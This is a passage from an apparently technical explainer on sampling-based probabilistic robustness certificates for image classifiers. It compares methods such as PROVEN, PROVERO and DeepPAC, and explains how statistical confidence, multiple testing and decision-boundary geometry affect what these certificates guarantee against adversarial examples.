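| 2 × 20 units | 0.0275 | 0.0486 | 0.350 | 7 |
| 3 × 20 units | 0.0224 | 0.0381 | 0.351 | 9 |
| 2 × 1,024 units | 0.0316 | 0.0553 | 0.607 | 11 |
| 3 × 1,024 units | 0.0240 | 0.0353 | 0.645 | 18 |
| 4 × 1,024 units | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.569 | 44 |

For a network of the largest size with tanh units in place of ReLUs, the ratio was 64. (The PROVEN radii for the tanh networks appear under ε = 0.001 but are identical to the ones Weng and colleagues published for ε = 0.0001. PROVEN's radius hardly depends on ε there, so this matters little.)

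In the table, the sampling radius for networks with 1,024 units per layer stays around 0.6 at every depth, while PROVEN's falls from 0.055 to 0.013. The ratio between the two radii grows because PROVEN's first step gets worse with depth. This suggests a less flattering reading than Anderson and Sojoudi's conclusion that their method is especially powerful for deep networks.

That step also gets worse as the ball grows. In the later paper, PROVEN's lower bound on the margin of the network with three layers of 1,024 units averages −111 at radius 0.05 and −729 at 0.1, while the smallest sampled margin falls only from 34 to 31. These figures are reliable for little more than the trend, because two of the figures at radius 0.01 can hardly both be right for the same images and rivals. PROVEN's bound implies that 99.9% of the ball has a margin above roughly 69, averaged over the images, yet the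 smallest margin among just 101 samples averages 37.

Which method is faster depends on ε. For the largest ReLU network, run on a laptop, sampling took about nine minutes at ε = 0.001, while PROVEN took about one minute. At ε = 0.25, sampling needed only 101 samples per test and finished in 1.5 seconds, while PROVEN took 55 seconds.

### What the radii mean

Anderson and Sojoudi label the worst-case column as the smallest adversarial distortion, but the verifier that produced those values gives only a lower bound on it. In the later paper, they computed the exact worst-case radius for the two smallest networks and found an average of about 0.07, roughly three times the lower bound. The sampling radius for those networks, 0.35, is about five times the exact one, although the two papers may have used different images. Balls of radius 0.35 contain adversarial examples, which is consistent with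 the certificate.

Whether 0.35 or 0.569 is a large change depends on the pixel scale, which neither Anderson and Sojoudi nor Weng and colleagues state. The pixel values probably span a range of width 1, as is common for MNIST, since on a scale from 0 to 255 an adversarial radius of 0.07 would be far less than one grey level, which isn't plausible for ordinary networks.

If the width is 1, a radius of 0.569 lets every pixel move more than halfway from black to white. The black background of a digit is already at the end of the range, so uniform noise pushes about half of the background pixels to values darker than black. Almost every sample is therefore an image that no scanner could produce. This doesn't affect the comparison with PROVEN, because both methods assume the same noise, but it makes the radii hard to relate to any real disturbance.

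### Two checks

To find out why PROVEN's radius was so much smaller, Anderson and Sojoudi also compared the methods on linear classifiers with random weights. A linear classifier's margin is already an affine function, so PROVEN's first step is exact and only Hoeffding's inequality can be loose. At ε = 0.001, the sampling radius was only about 1.6 times PROVEN's, which strongly suggests that the worst-case first step accounts for most of the 44-fold difference on the deep network.

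The remaining gap is close to what simple theory predicts. With many inputs, a linear classifier's margin under uniform noise is close to normally distributed. If the search stops where the true error rate is 0.7/N, with N as in the MNIST runs, the sampling radius should be 1.60 times PROVEN's at ε = 0.001, 1.34 times at 0.1 and 1.17 times at 0.25. The measured ratios for the classifier with 1,000 inputs were 1.59, 1.34 and 1.18. At ε = 0.25, the search is meant to find the radius at which the classifier gets a quarter of the ball wrong. By the same calculation, that radius is about 3.7 times the one the search reports.

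In the other check, Anderson and Sojoudi took one image per ReLU network, drew over 48,000 new inputs from the ball their method had certified, and measured how often the correct class still beat the chosen rival. Every certificate held, with error rates far below the allowed ε. At ε = 0.001, the highest error rate was 0.006%, or about three errors where the certificate allowed 48. At ε = 0.25, it was 0.31%.

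This result confirms that the certificates were true, and Anderson and Sojoudi also take it as confirmation that the radii are accurate. But the network erred on only 0.31% of a ball, far below the limit of 25%, so ε is a poor estimate of the error rate at the radius found.

A tester can use more of the allowance by ignoring a few of the lowest margins. Ignoring the 29 lowest of 5,000 corresponds to the count that allows 29 errors, and the 30th-smallest margin is also a valid lower bound on m*. For the two-pixel classifier at r = 0.11, the ball fails if the tester uses the smallest margin, which is typically about −0.033, but passes with the 30th-smallest, which is typically about 0.008.

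## What exactly does such a certificate promise?

Counting errors and recording the smallest margin both lead to the same kind of claim about a ball. The claim contains two probabilities, and people usually misread it by ignoring one or combining the two.

### Two layers of probability

The inner probability, limited by ε, is about one future perturbation. The outer one, limited by δ, is about the samples. Together they give

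P_samples( the test certifies the ball, and P_x(g(x) ≤ 0) > ε ) ≤ δ,

where PROVERO's ε is θ + τ.

Suppose a network passes the zero-error test with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. This means it classified all 688 random perturbations correctly. A network that misclassifies more than 1% of perturbations drawn the same way would pass with probability at most 0.001.

The outer layer of probability, δ, can't be removed, because any finite sample may be unrepresentative. Campi and colleagues point out that a tester could even draw the same case N times. But lowering δ from one in a thousand to one in ten billion raises the sample size only from 688 to 2,292.

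For this reason people often leave δ out. *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) describes a region as containing a network's output with probability at least 0.9, "disregarding" a δ of 0.00001. Leaving out a δ that small does no harm, but leaving out the δ of 0.01 that Baluta and colleagues use would hide a risk as large as some of the error rates they certify.

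A user who wants a single number can calculate the chance that a ball passes and the network then gets the next random perturbation wrong. If the true error rate is p, this chance is p(1 − p)^688. It is largest when p is 1/689, where it equals about 0.05%.

### Three misreadings

A network can receive such a certificate and still have adversarial examples, as the two-pixel classifier does at r = 0.11. The most tempting misreading, that the certificate rules them out, may come partly from randomized smoothing, which does get a worst-case guarantee from random samples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that guarantee only for a new classifier, not for the original network. The new classifier outputs whichever class the original network chooses most often under Gaussian noise.

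Another misreading is "there is a 99.9% chance that this input is safe". The 99.9% describes the test before anyone draws the samples. Afterwards, the ball's error rate is either low enough or not, and how much to trust a pass depends on what share of the balls were bad to begin with. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 balls have error rates just above 1% and the other ten have no errors. The test passes all ten good balls and, on average, about one bad one, so roughly 9% of the certificates are false. If all 1,000 balls were bad, every certificate would be false. The guarantee holds in both cases because it only limits each bad ball's chance of passing to 0.1%.

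The certificate applies only to the noise distribution the tester sampled from, so it doesn't promise safety under any noise. The term "distribution-free" can suggest that it does. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), for instance, correctly calls the scenario bound "distribution-free", which means that the tester may choose any distribution to sample from, without assuming that it is Gaussian or bounded.

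### What has to be true

The samples must be independent. Suppose a tester photographs a road sign under 86 random lighting conditions and takes eight nearly identical frames of each. That makes 688 images but only 86 independent trials. A network that fails under slightly more than 1% of lighting conditions would pass all 86 about 42% of the time, instead of the intended 0.1%.

Dependence can also be partial. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) uses a pool of language-model answers, with an average of 4.74 per problem. Errors on the same problem have a correlation of 0.45. By the usual formula for clustered samples, about 2.7 of these answers provide as much information as one independent answer.

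The network must also be fixed before the sampling starts. If a developer retrains it on the samples it got wrong and then repeats the test with the same samples, it may pass because it has learned them, even if it still fails on other inputs. Choosing among saved versions of a network is a milder form of the same mistake. If 50 versions all have error rates just above 1% and the developer tests each on the same 688 samples, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 5%. Testing the chosen version on new samples solves both problems. Later changes to the network also void the certificate. These include compiling it for new hardware, which can alter some answers (ProCerDCL checks for this).

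Finally, future perturbations must come from the distribution that the tester sampled. The dimming lamp broke this condition without leaving the ball.

If a certificate limits the error rate to ε under the sampled noise, and the real noise is never more than c times as likely to produce any given input, then the real error rate is at most cε. This limit can be reassuring with two pixels but rarely is with 784. Suppose the tester draws each pixel's change uniformly between −r and r, but the real changes come from a range 1% smaller. Then c is (1/0.99)^784, or about 2,600, so a certified limit of 1% tells us nothing about the real error rate. The smaller ball takes up only about 0.04% of the larger one, so a network could misclassify all of it without making the certificate false. Real networks are unlikely to fail this way, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

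Zhao recommends matching the perturbations to the conditions the system will meet in operation, and deriving the radius from the system's specification. Uniform sampling from a ball isn't designed to match those conditions. Campi and colleagues allow for such sampling, noting that the probabilities in the scenario approach sometimes express only how much weight the designer gives each case. On that reading, ε measures a share of the ball's volume, not how often the network will fail in operation.

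### Why the size of the network doesn't matter

Each sample produces one right or wrong answer, whatever happens inside the network. The tester estimates how often the answer is wrong, just as one could estimate how often a coin lands heads by flipping it repeatedly, so the number of layers or pixels makes no difference.

Fitting more numbers to the samples requires a larger sample. In their paper on output regions, Anderson and Sojoudi use 291 samples to fit a region described by three numbers, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. The same formula gives 251 samples for a single number.

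Worst-case verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that counting exactly how many inputs violate a property is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. Sampling is compatible with these results because it solves neither problem. It can't tell a perfect network from a nearly perfect one, and verification is hard because it has to make that distinction.

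To certify that the ball contains no adversarial examples, a tester needs a number of samples that depends on the input dimension, because ε must shrink as the dimension grows. Suppose that each of 784 pixels can go up one grey level, go down one, or stay the same. The ball then contains 3^784 images, or about 10^374. To rule out a single adversarial example, ε would have to be below 10^−374. The zero-error test with δ = 0.001 would then need about seven times as many samples as there are images, so checking every image would be quicker.

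### Testing many radii

So far δ has covered one test of one ball. A tester who wants the largest certifiable radius runs many tests, and each one is another chance for a bad ball to pass. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the extreme case, where every hypothesis tested is false and the tests are independent. The chance of at least one false pass then approaches 1 as the number of tests grows.

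The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. For ten radii and a total δ of 0.001, each test gets a δ of 0.0001 and needs 917 samples instead of 688. Even a thousand radii would require only 1,375 samples each.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, build a similar correction into their tool, ε-ProVe. It applies the zero-error test to a region of inputs and, if the samples give mixed results, splits the region in two and tests each half. For an error rate of 0.5% and a total δ of 0.001, one region needs 1,379 samples, while covering up to 10,000 regions takes about 3,250 per region. The theorem mistakenly counts only the regions that the tool returns. It should count all the regions tested, because each test of a bad region could give a false pass. The 3,500 samples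 used in the experiments are enough for about 41,000 tests.

A tester can avoid the correction by fixing the order of the radii in advance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) recommends this for choosing the settings of a prediction system, and it works just as well for radii. The tester goes through a preset list from the smallest radius to the largest and stops at the first failure. The search can certify a bad radius only if it passes the first bad radius on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. So 688 samples per radius are enough, however long the list is.

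*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* compares the Bonferroni correction with two preset orders in 300 trials of a search for an acceptable policy on when a language model should answer. The Bonferroni correction approved no policy in any trial, while the preset orders approved a policy in 23 and 22 trials.

### Does the bisection search need a correction?

Anderson and Sojoudi use the same δ at every step of their bisection search, yet they claim confidence 1 − δ for the final radius. Each result determines the next radius, and the search continues after a failure, so the tests don't follow a preset order. If the network's error rate were just above ε at every radius tried, each step would have a probability of about δ of a false pass. With 688 samples per step, a ten-step search could produce at least one false pass about 1% of the time instead of 0.1%.

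Their sample size rescues the claim. Because N is at least (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1), a ball with an error rate above ε passes with probability at most

(1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN) ≤ δ²/e².

Over k steps the risk is at most kδ²/e², which is no more than δ as long as k ≤ e²/δ, or about 7.4/δ. The paper's δ of 0.00001 allows around 739,000 steps, and narrowing a range of width 1 to 0.00001 takes 17. The stated confidence is therefore correct, but only because the formula requires more than twice as many samples as one test needs.

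A tester who switches to the smaller sample size loses this protection and should divide δ by the number of steps. The correction protects against networks whose error rate levels off just above ε, which a tester can't identify beforehand. In most cases it turns out to be unnecessary. On the two-pixel image with ε = 0.01, an uncorrected bisection between 0 and 0.2 with 688 samples per step would end at too large a radius only three or four times in a million, because the error rate climbs steeply past the limit.

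Baluta and colleagues have a similar problem. PROVERO divides δ among its tests of a single ball, but they describe no correction for trying different radii when they compute adversarial hardness, and they still claim 99% confidence in the result. Trying eleven radii, as they did for MNIST images in another experiment, could in principle raise the risk of error to 11%. The actual risk is probably much lower here too, because with their settings for hardness, the final test passes a ball just over the limit of 0.002 less than once in 10,000 runs.

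They go too far, though, when they infer from hardness that the density of adversarial examples is low at all smaller radii. A test at one radius doesn't establish that, for the same reason it doesn't cover noise 1% smaller.

### Certifying many images

The same arithmetic applies to images. If a tester checks 100 images with δ = 0.01, as Baluta and colleagues did for each network, the expected number of false certificates is at most one, but the chance of at least one can be as high as 63%. To be 99% confident that all the certificates are true, the tester needs δ = 0.0001 for each. Across their 36,971 tests, a δ of 0.01 allows about 370 wrong answers on average. The real number was surely far smaller, since reaching 370 would require the ball in every test to be right at the limit.

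The limit also depends on the number of images tested, not the number certified. Suppose a method tests 1,000 images and certifies 100. With δ = 0.01, about nine of those 100 certificates could be false. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual setting for randomized smoothing, a δ of 0.001, as a 0.1% chance of returning a falsely certified image. That is right for each image tested, but the share of certificates that are false can be higher.

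### What a small error rate costs

The table gives the zero-error sample size for δ = 0.001, for a single ball and for each of ten radii under the Bonferroni correction. The times assume 0.003 seconds per sample, which Baluta and colleagues measured on ImageNet networks.

| Error rate ε | Samples, one ball | GPU time, one ball | Samples per radius, ten radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 688 | 2 seconds | 917 |
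| 10⁻³ | 6,905 | 21 seconds | 9,206 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 69,075 | 3.5 minutes | 92,099 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 690,773 | 35 minutes | 921,030 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6,907,752 | 5.8 hours | 9,210,336 |

Rare-event methods can reach lower rates with fewer samples, but their guarantees are different.

Which row a safety case needs depends on what the rest of the system does with a wrong frame. Suppose a camera classifies ten frames per second, or 36,000 per hour, with noise that matches the sampled distribution. An error rate of 10⁻² allows 360 wrong frames an hour, while 10⁻⁶ allows about one every 28 hours. A brake that reacts to a single frame needs a much lower error rate than one that reacts only when several frames agree, although requiring agreement helps less when errors occur together, as they tend to on successive frames.

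Zhao notes that standards such as IEC 61508 and DO-178C set risk limits according to how critical the system is. For an emergency shutdown system, for example, the limit can be a probability of failure per demand. These limits apply to the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, so an engineer has to work out what they require of the network. According to Zhao, there is still no rigorous general method for doing this.

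A safety case also has to cover images that nobody has tested, and a certificate for one ball, or for 100, gives no guarantee about the next image. The zero-error test can provide one if the tester also draws the images at random. If the network correctly classifies one random perturbation of each of 688 images drawn independently from those the system will meet, then, with 99.9% confidence, it misclassifies at most 1% of perturbed images overall. That figure is an average, so the network could still fail on most perturbations of a few images.

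## Why can a certified region contain adversarial examples that are easy to find?

In a random perturbation, some pixel changes lower the score of the correct answer and others raise it, so their effects mostly cancel out. An attacker chooses every change to lower the score, so the effects add up. This difference grows with the number of pixels, and at ordinary image sizes a certificate can be true at a radius tens of times larger than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

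### A linear margin

Suppose that the margin near an image is linear:

g(x̂ + u) = m + w·u.

Here m is the margin of the original image, which is positive because the network classifies the image correctly, u lists the change to each pixel, and w lists one weight per pixel. The product w·u is the sum of each change times its weight.

The worst perturbation in a ball of radius r changes every pixel by r in the direction that lowers the margin. Each pixel then costs r times its absolute weight, so the total loss is r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The margin reaches zero at the worst-case radius

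r* = m / ‖w‖₁.

Now draw each change uniformly between −r and r instead. Each has a variance of r²/3, and the variances of independent changes add, so the margin has a standard deviation of

r‖w‖₂ / √3,

where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With hundreds of similar weights, the margin is close to normally distributed. A normal quantity falls more than 2.326 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time, and more than 3.090 standard deviations below it 0.1% of the time. Call this number z. The network's error rate is exactly ε when m equals z standard deviations, which happens at a radius of

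r* × (√3 / z) × ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂.

If all n weights have the same absolute value, ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ is √n, and the radius is √(3n)/z times the worst-case one. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so √(3n) is 48.5, and a certificate can be true at about 21 times the worst-case radius for ε = 0.01 and about 16 times for ε = 0.001. For a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 inputs, the ratios rise to about 41 and 31.

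Equal weights are the extreme case because they maximize ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂. If one pixel carries all the weight, random changes to other pixels can't cancel its effect, and for ε = 0.01 the largest certified radius is only 1.02 times the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

For example, if all 784 weights are 1 or −1 and m is 7.84, the worst-case radius is 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255. A certificate with ε = 0.01 is true up to a radius of 0.208, or 53 grey levels.

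At a radius of 0.1, ten times the worst-case radius, the network misclassifies about six random perturbations in ten million. A tester who draws 688 samples will almost certainly see no errors. The smallest margin in the sample will typically be about 2.8, while the true minimum in that ball is −70.6.

Requiring a lower error rate doesn't help much, because z grows slowly as the error rate falls. At ε = 10⁻⁶, which takes 6.9 million samples to certify, the ratio for 784 pixels is still about 10. At twice the worst-case radius, Hoeffding's inequality puts the error rate below 10⁻⁴², which is far too low for any random test to detect.

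### How little an attacker has to know

An attacker only needs the sign of each weight to find the worst corner of the ball. If the attacker can see inside the network, one gradient computation gives all 784 signs, which is how a PGD attack chooses its first step. An attacker who can see only the scores can run the network on the original image and then on 784 copies, each with a different pixel changed. That takes 785 runs, not many more than the 688 in the zero-error test.

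The attacker can get nearly half of the signs wrong. At the radius of 0.208, an attacker who changes every pixel by the full amount needs 411 of the 784 changes to go in the harmful direction. Tossing a coin for each pixel would get 392 right on average, so the attacker only has to do slightly better than chance across the image.

### Sampling from the corners

Since the worst perturbation is a corner of the ball, a tester might draw only corners, changing every pixel by exactly r up or down. Each change then has a variance of r² instead of r²/3. The standard deviation of the margin grows by a factor of √3, and the largest radius at which a certificate is true shrinks by the same factor. This table gives that radius as a multiple of the worst-case one, for equal weights:

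| Inputs | Error rate ε | Uniform draws | Corner draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 10⁻² | 21 | 12 |
| 784 | 10⁻³ | 16 | 9 |
| 784 | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 6 |
| 3,072 | 10⁻² | 41 | 24 |
| 3,072 | 10⁻³ | 31 | 18 |
| 3,072 | 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 12 |

Drawing only corners is a stricter test than drawing uniformly. At a radius of 0.208, the network gets about 9% of corners wrong, compared with 1% of uniform draws. But the changes still cancel, so most of the gap remains. The chance of drawing the worst corner is 1 in 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 1 in 10²³⁶.

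The gap can almost disappear if the pixels change together. The dimming lamp, for example, darkens every pixel by the same random amount between 0 and r. If all the weights are positive, the network's error rate reaches 1% at 1.01 times the worst-case radius. If half of the weights are 1 and half are −1, the worst-case radius is the same, but dimming doesn't affect the margin, so the certificate is true at every radius.

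### The ratios in the MNIST experiments

At ε = 0.001, the sampling radii that Anderson and Sojoudi report for their ReLU networks are 13 to 59 times the worst-case radii listed beside them. A linear margin, as in the linear example, could produce a ratio of at most about 12, because their search settles at an error rate well below ε.

Most of the excess probably comes from the worst-case column, which holds only lower bounds. The ratio was about 5 for the two smallest networks when computed from their exact radii. A linear margin would give the same ratio if about 135 pixels had equal weight and the rest had none. Nobody has exact radii for the larger networks, so a ratio of 59 is weak evidence of how much the two kinds of robustness differ.

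### From linear margins to networks

The decision boundary, the surface where the correct class and a rival class have equal scores, is a plane when the margin is linear. A network's margin isn't linear, but the argument mainly requires the boundary to be nearly flat.

The theorems below mostly measure distance by the Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squared changes. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) showed that a linear classifier tolerates random noise about √d times larger than the worst-case perturbation, where d is the number of inputs. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to curved boundaries. It compares the distance from an image to the nearest adversarial example with the distance at which the label changes along a random direction, forwards or backwards.

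For a linear classifier and one rival class, their theorem puts this ratio between 0.31√d and 33√d with at least 90% probability. The upper end is so high because a random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary.

They also let an attacker search for the worst perturbation within a random subspace, a set of perturbations built from k randomly chosen directions. The factor then falls to about √(d/k), and the constants are close to 1 once k is in the hundreds. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times the worst-case size. On four networks, tested with 1,000 images each, the average ratio was within 10% of √(d/k) for every subspace size they tried, from the full input dimension down to a hundredth of it.

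The theorem requires a curved boundary to be smooth and bend very little. The measure of bending is the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary at its most sharply curved point without crossing it. For a single random direction in 784 dimensions and a guarantee that holds with 80% probability, this radius would have to be more than four million times the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition everywhere. Fawzi and colleagues didn't measure this curvature, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They relied instead on two-dimensional slices in which the boundary looked nearly straight. The theorem's predictions matched their experiments well, which suggests that the condition is much stricter than necessary.

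Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, cover the uniform noise that the certificates use. For a linear classifier and the L-infinity ball, they prove that the noise radius is

‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ × r*,

up to constants that depend on ε but not on the image or the number of pixels. This is the factor from the worked example. If the weights point in a random direction, it approaches 0.8√d as d grows.

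Franceschi and colleagues' condition for networks is easier to satisfy than a limit on curvature, and it doesn't require a smooth boundary. The part of the boundary within reach of the noise must fit between two parallel planes on either side of the nearest adversarial example. If the gap between that example and each plane is a fraction γ of the example's distance from the image, the bounds loosen by factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ. However, the noise reaches much farther than the nearest adversarial example, so the boundary has to stay nearly flat over a region many times larger than the worst-case ball. Franceschi and colleagues add that the condition need only hold with high probability.

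They tested a version of the formula on VGG-19, an ImageNet network with about 150,000 inputs, using a constant fitted to a linear MNIST classifier. For ε = 0.015, the formula predicts that uniform noise can be about 158 times larger than the worst-case perturbation, and the measured values for 200 images were close to this. They also tested rounding the pixel values, and most images could be cut to 3 bits, or eight brightness levels, per colour without changing the network's answer.

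Baluta and colleagues found that their hardness measure rises with the PGD distance. A factor that stays roughly constant from image to image would also explain this.

### From an error rate to a distance

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use the error rate in Gaussian noise to infer how far away the nearest error is. This noise adds an independent, normally distributed change with standard deviation σ to each pixel.

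For a linear margin the calculation is short. The Euclidean distance D to the nearest error is m/‖w‖₂, and under this noise the margin has a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂. The error rate μ is therefore the chance that a normal quantity falls more than D/σ standard deviations below its mean, which gives

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point below which a standard normal quantity falls with probability μ. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, D is 0.23. With 3,072 inputs, a typical noisy image lies 5.54 from the original, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noise. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles D.

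Ford and colleagues found that several networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, nearly follow this formula. They measured the noise level at which the error rate around each image was 1% and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. They conclude that adversarial examples aren't surprisingly close, given how often these networks fail in noise.

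The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for any classifier, provided the noise is Gaussian. If the error rate in the noise is μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This theorem bounds distances from the noisy images, so applying the formula to the original image still requires a nearly flat boundary.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a certified region contains adversarial examples. It requires a minimum error rate, while a certificate only says that the rate is at most ε, so the rate may be zero. If the margin is linear, a certificate gives some protection against attack. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.01, a true certificate at radius r means that the worst-case radius is at least about r/21. This bound can fail if the boundary is curved, because a small pocket of errors could lie right next to the image and random samples would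 almost never land in it.

### How well the flat picture fits

For each image, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, used an attack to find a small adversarial perturbation, then compared it with 2,000 random perturbations drawn from a Euclidean ball whose radius was a multiple of the adversarial perturbation's size. For the three smaller datasets, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes, and the table gives medians over neighbouring pairs. All results are for test images.

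| Dataset | Inputs | Images an attack changed | Of these, changed by noise at 2× | At 5× | At 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 3% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97% | – | – | 1.4% |

The noise columns count an image if at least one of the 2,000 draws changed its label. Noise twice the size of the adversarial perturbation changes the label of almost none of the vulnerable images, and on ImageNet this is true even of noise ten times the size.

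Sutton and colleagues prove that near a flat boundary, the chance that random noise causes an error is exponentially small in the number of inputs, d. This agrees with the √d results, because the chance is exponentially small when the noise is a fixed multiple of the worst-case distance, but errors become common once that multiple approaches √d. They describe an exception: if the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as d grows, random noise keeps causing errors at a steady rate.

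Assuming flat decision boundaries gives roughly the right scale but predicts poorly for individual images. On Fashion-MNIST, it predicts that 2,000 draws of noise would change the classification of almost no vulnerable images when the noise is five times the size of the adversarial perturbation, and about 99% of them at ten times. The actual figures were 13% and 57%. On CIFAR-10, it predicts almost none even at ten times, but the actual figure was 41%. The boundaries may be curved, or the attack may have missed closer adversarial examples, in which case the true multiples are larger than stated.

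Training can break the relationship between accuracy in noise and resistance to attack. Ford and colleagues examined an MNIST network trained to resist small L-infinity attacks. It resisted them, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinarily trained network. Ranking the two by accuracy in noise would therefore wrongly suggest that the ordinary network resists these attacks better. Earlier work had found that the attack-trained network rounds each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

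Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundaries of CIFAR-10 networks around 100 test images. Starting from the nearest adversarial example, they searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close, and the distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next. Adversarial examples therefore fill large regions near an image, and random sampling misses them because random directions rarely point towards those regions.

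Their measurements also show that the boundary bends noticeably more in the directions an attack finds than in random ones. Of the older theorems, the one by Fawzi and colleagues assumes a limit on curvature at every point, which these measurements make hard to justify. The looser condition of Franceschi and colleagues looks reasonable because random noise mostly meets the flatter directions. Training on adversarial examples made the boundary both flatter and more distant.

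Two other papers extend the mathematics to new settings. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the isoperimetric approach to convolutional networks with random weights, but does not settle whether the result holds for trained networks. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses the cancellation of random changes to guarantee that the answer stays correct with a stated probability if the margin exceeds the average loss from bounded noise by a large enough amount. The paper calculates this amount from Hoeffding's inequality or a similar bound.

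## What did the critics say a constant model throws away?

A tester who samples a ball gets hundreds of scores at known points, which the two certificates reduce to a count of errors or a single margin. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC Learning*, the first version of the DeepPAC paper, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier methods "only look at the samples". DeepPAC also relies only on samples, but it uses them to fit a model of the margin. In the later version, Li and colleagues argued more precisely that the earlier methods also fit a model, but that their model is a constant, which is "too weak" to describe how a network behaves in the ball.

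### Models with an error band

Let h be a simple function that approximates the margin g. Li and colleagues call h a PAC model of g, with error band λ, if

P(|h(x) − g(x)| ≤ λ) ≥ 1 − ε.

h is within λ of the true margin on all but a fraction ε of the ball. Because h is fitted to random samples, the procedure can guarantee this only with confidence 1 − δ.

A network is PAC-model robust on the ball if it has a PAC model that satisfies

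h(x) − λ > 0 for every x in B(x̂, r).

A model's lower edge is the lowest value of h(x) − λ in the ball. PAC-model robustness means that some model has a positive lower edge. For the two-pixel classifier, the model h(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 matches the margin exactly, so its band is zero. At r = 0.05 the model's lower edge is 0.2, so the classifier is PAC-model robust.

*Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces the technique of fitting a band around data to work from 1990 that used linear programming to find the narrowest intervals containing all the observed outputs. Later work on such "interval predictor models" added guarantees from the scenario approach. The strip around 1,650 random points was one such model, a straight line with a band. DeepPAC applies the technique to a network's margin and checks whether the lower side of the band stays above zero.

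### The earlier methods as constants

Counting fits the definition if we replace the margin with c(x), which is 1 when the network is right and 0 when it is wrong. The model is then the constant 1, with a band of width zero. It matches c(x) on all but a share ε of the ball exactly when the error rate is at most ε. Baluta and colleagues test this condition with ε = θ + τ.

The smallest-margin method takes one more step, because Anderson and Sojoudi bound the margin only from below, while a PAC model has a band on both sides. The constant with the narrowest band containing every sampled margin is the midpoint between the smallest and largest sampled margins, with a band of half the distance between them on each side. The lower edge of this model is the smallest sampled margin, m̂, so the best-fitting constant passes exactly when m̂ is positive. On the two-pixel ball at r = 0.05, the constant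 is about 0.4 and the band about 0.19, so the lower edge is about 0.21.

This version needs more samples because the tester now chooses two numbers, the constant and the band. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the exact scenario bound requires 920 samples instead of 688. The additional samples are needed to cover the upper side of the band, which the certificate doesn't use.

The reinterpretation is accurate but slightly unfair, since neither of the earlier groups set out to describe the network. Their proofs need only the share of inputs that fall below a threshold, and others introduced the model when they rewrote the result. Whether a constant is too weak depends on what a user wants to know beyond that share.

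### How close each sample came to failure

Counting successes ignores how wide the margin was in each one. Anderson and Sojoudi criticize Zakrzewski's method for this, saying it can issue only binary certificates. But their own method keeps only the smallest of 688 margins. If that margin is 0.02, the certificate is the same whether the other 687 are also close to 0.02 or all above 0.3.

### The direction in which the margin falls

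Both certificates also ignore where in the ball each sample was. Shuffling the margins among the inputs would change neither certificate, but it would distort an affine model, whose weights describe how the margin changes with each pixel.

For example, compare the two-pixel classifier with another whose margin is 0.4 + 2(x₁ − x₂). Around the image with both pixels at 0.6, the two margins have the same distribution, so the same constant model fits both. But the first classifier fails when both pixels darken, and the second when x₁ darkens and x₂ brightens. The weights of an affine model show which corner of the ball to check. Li and colleagues use their fitted weights this way to propose adversarial examples, and also to show which pixels matter most to a classification.

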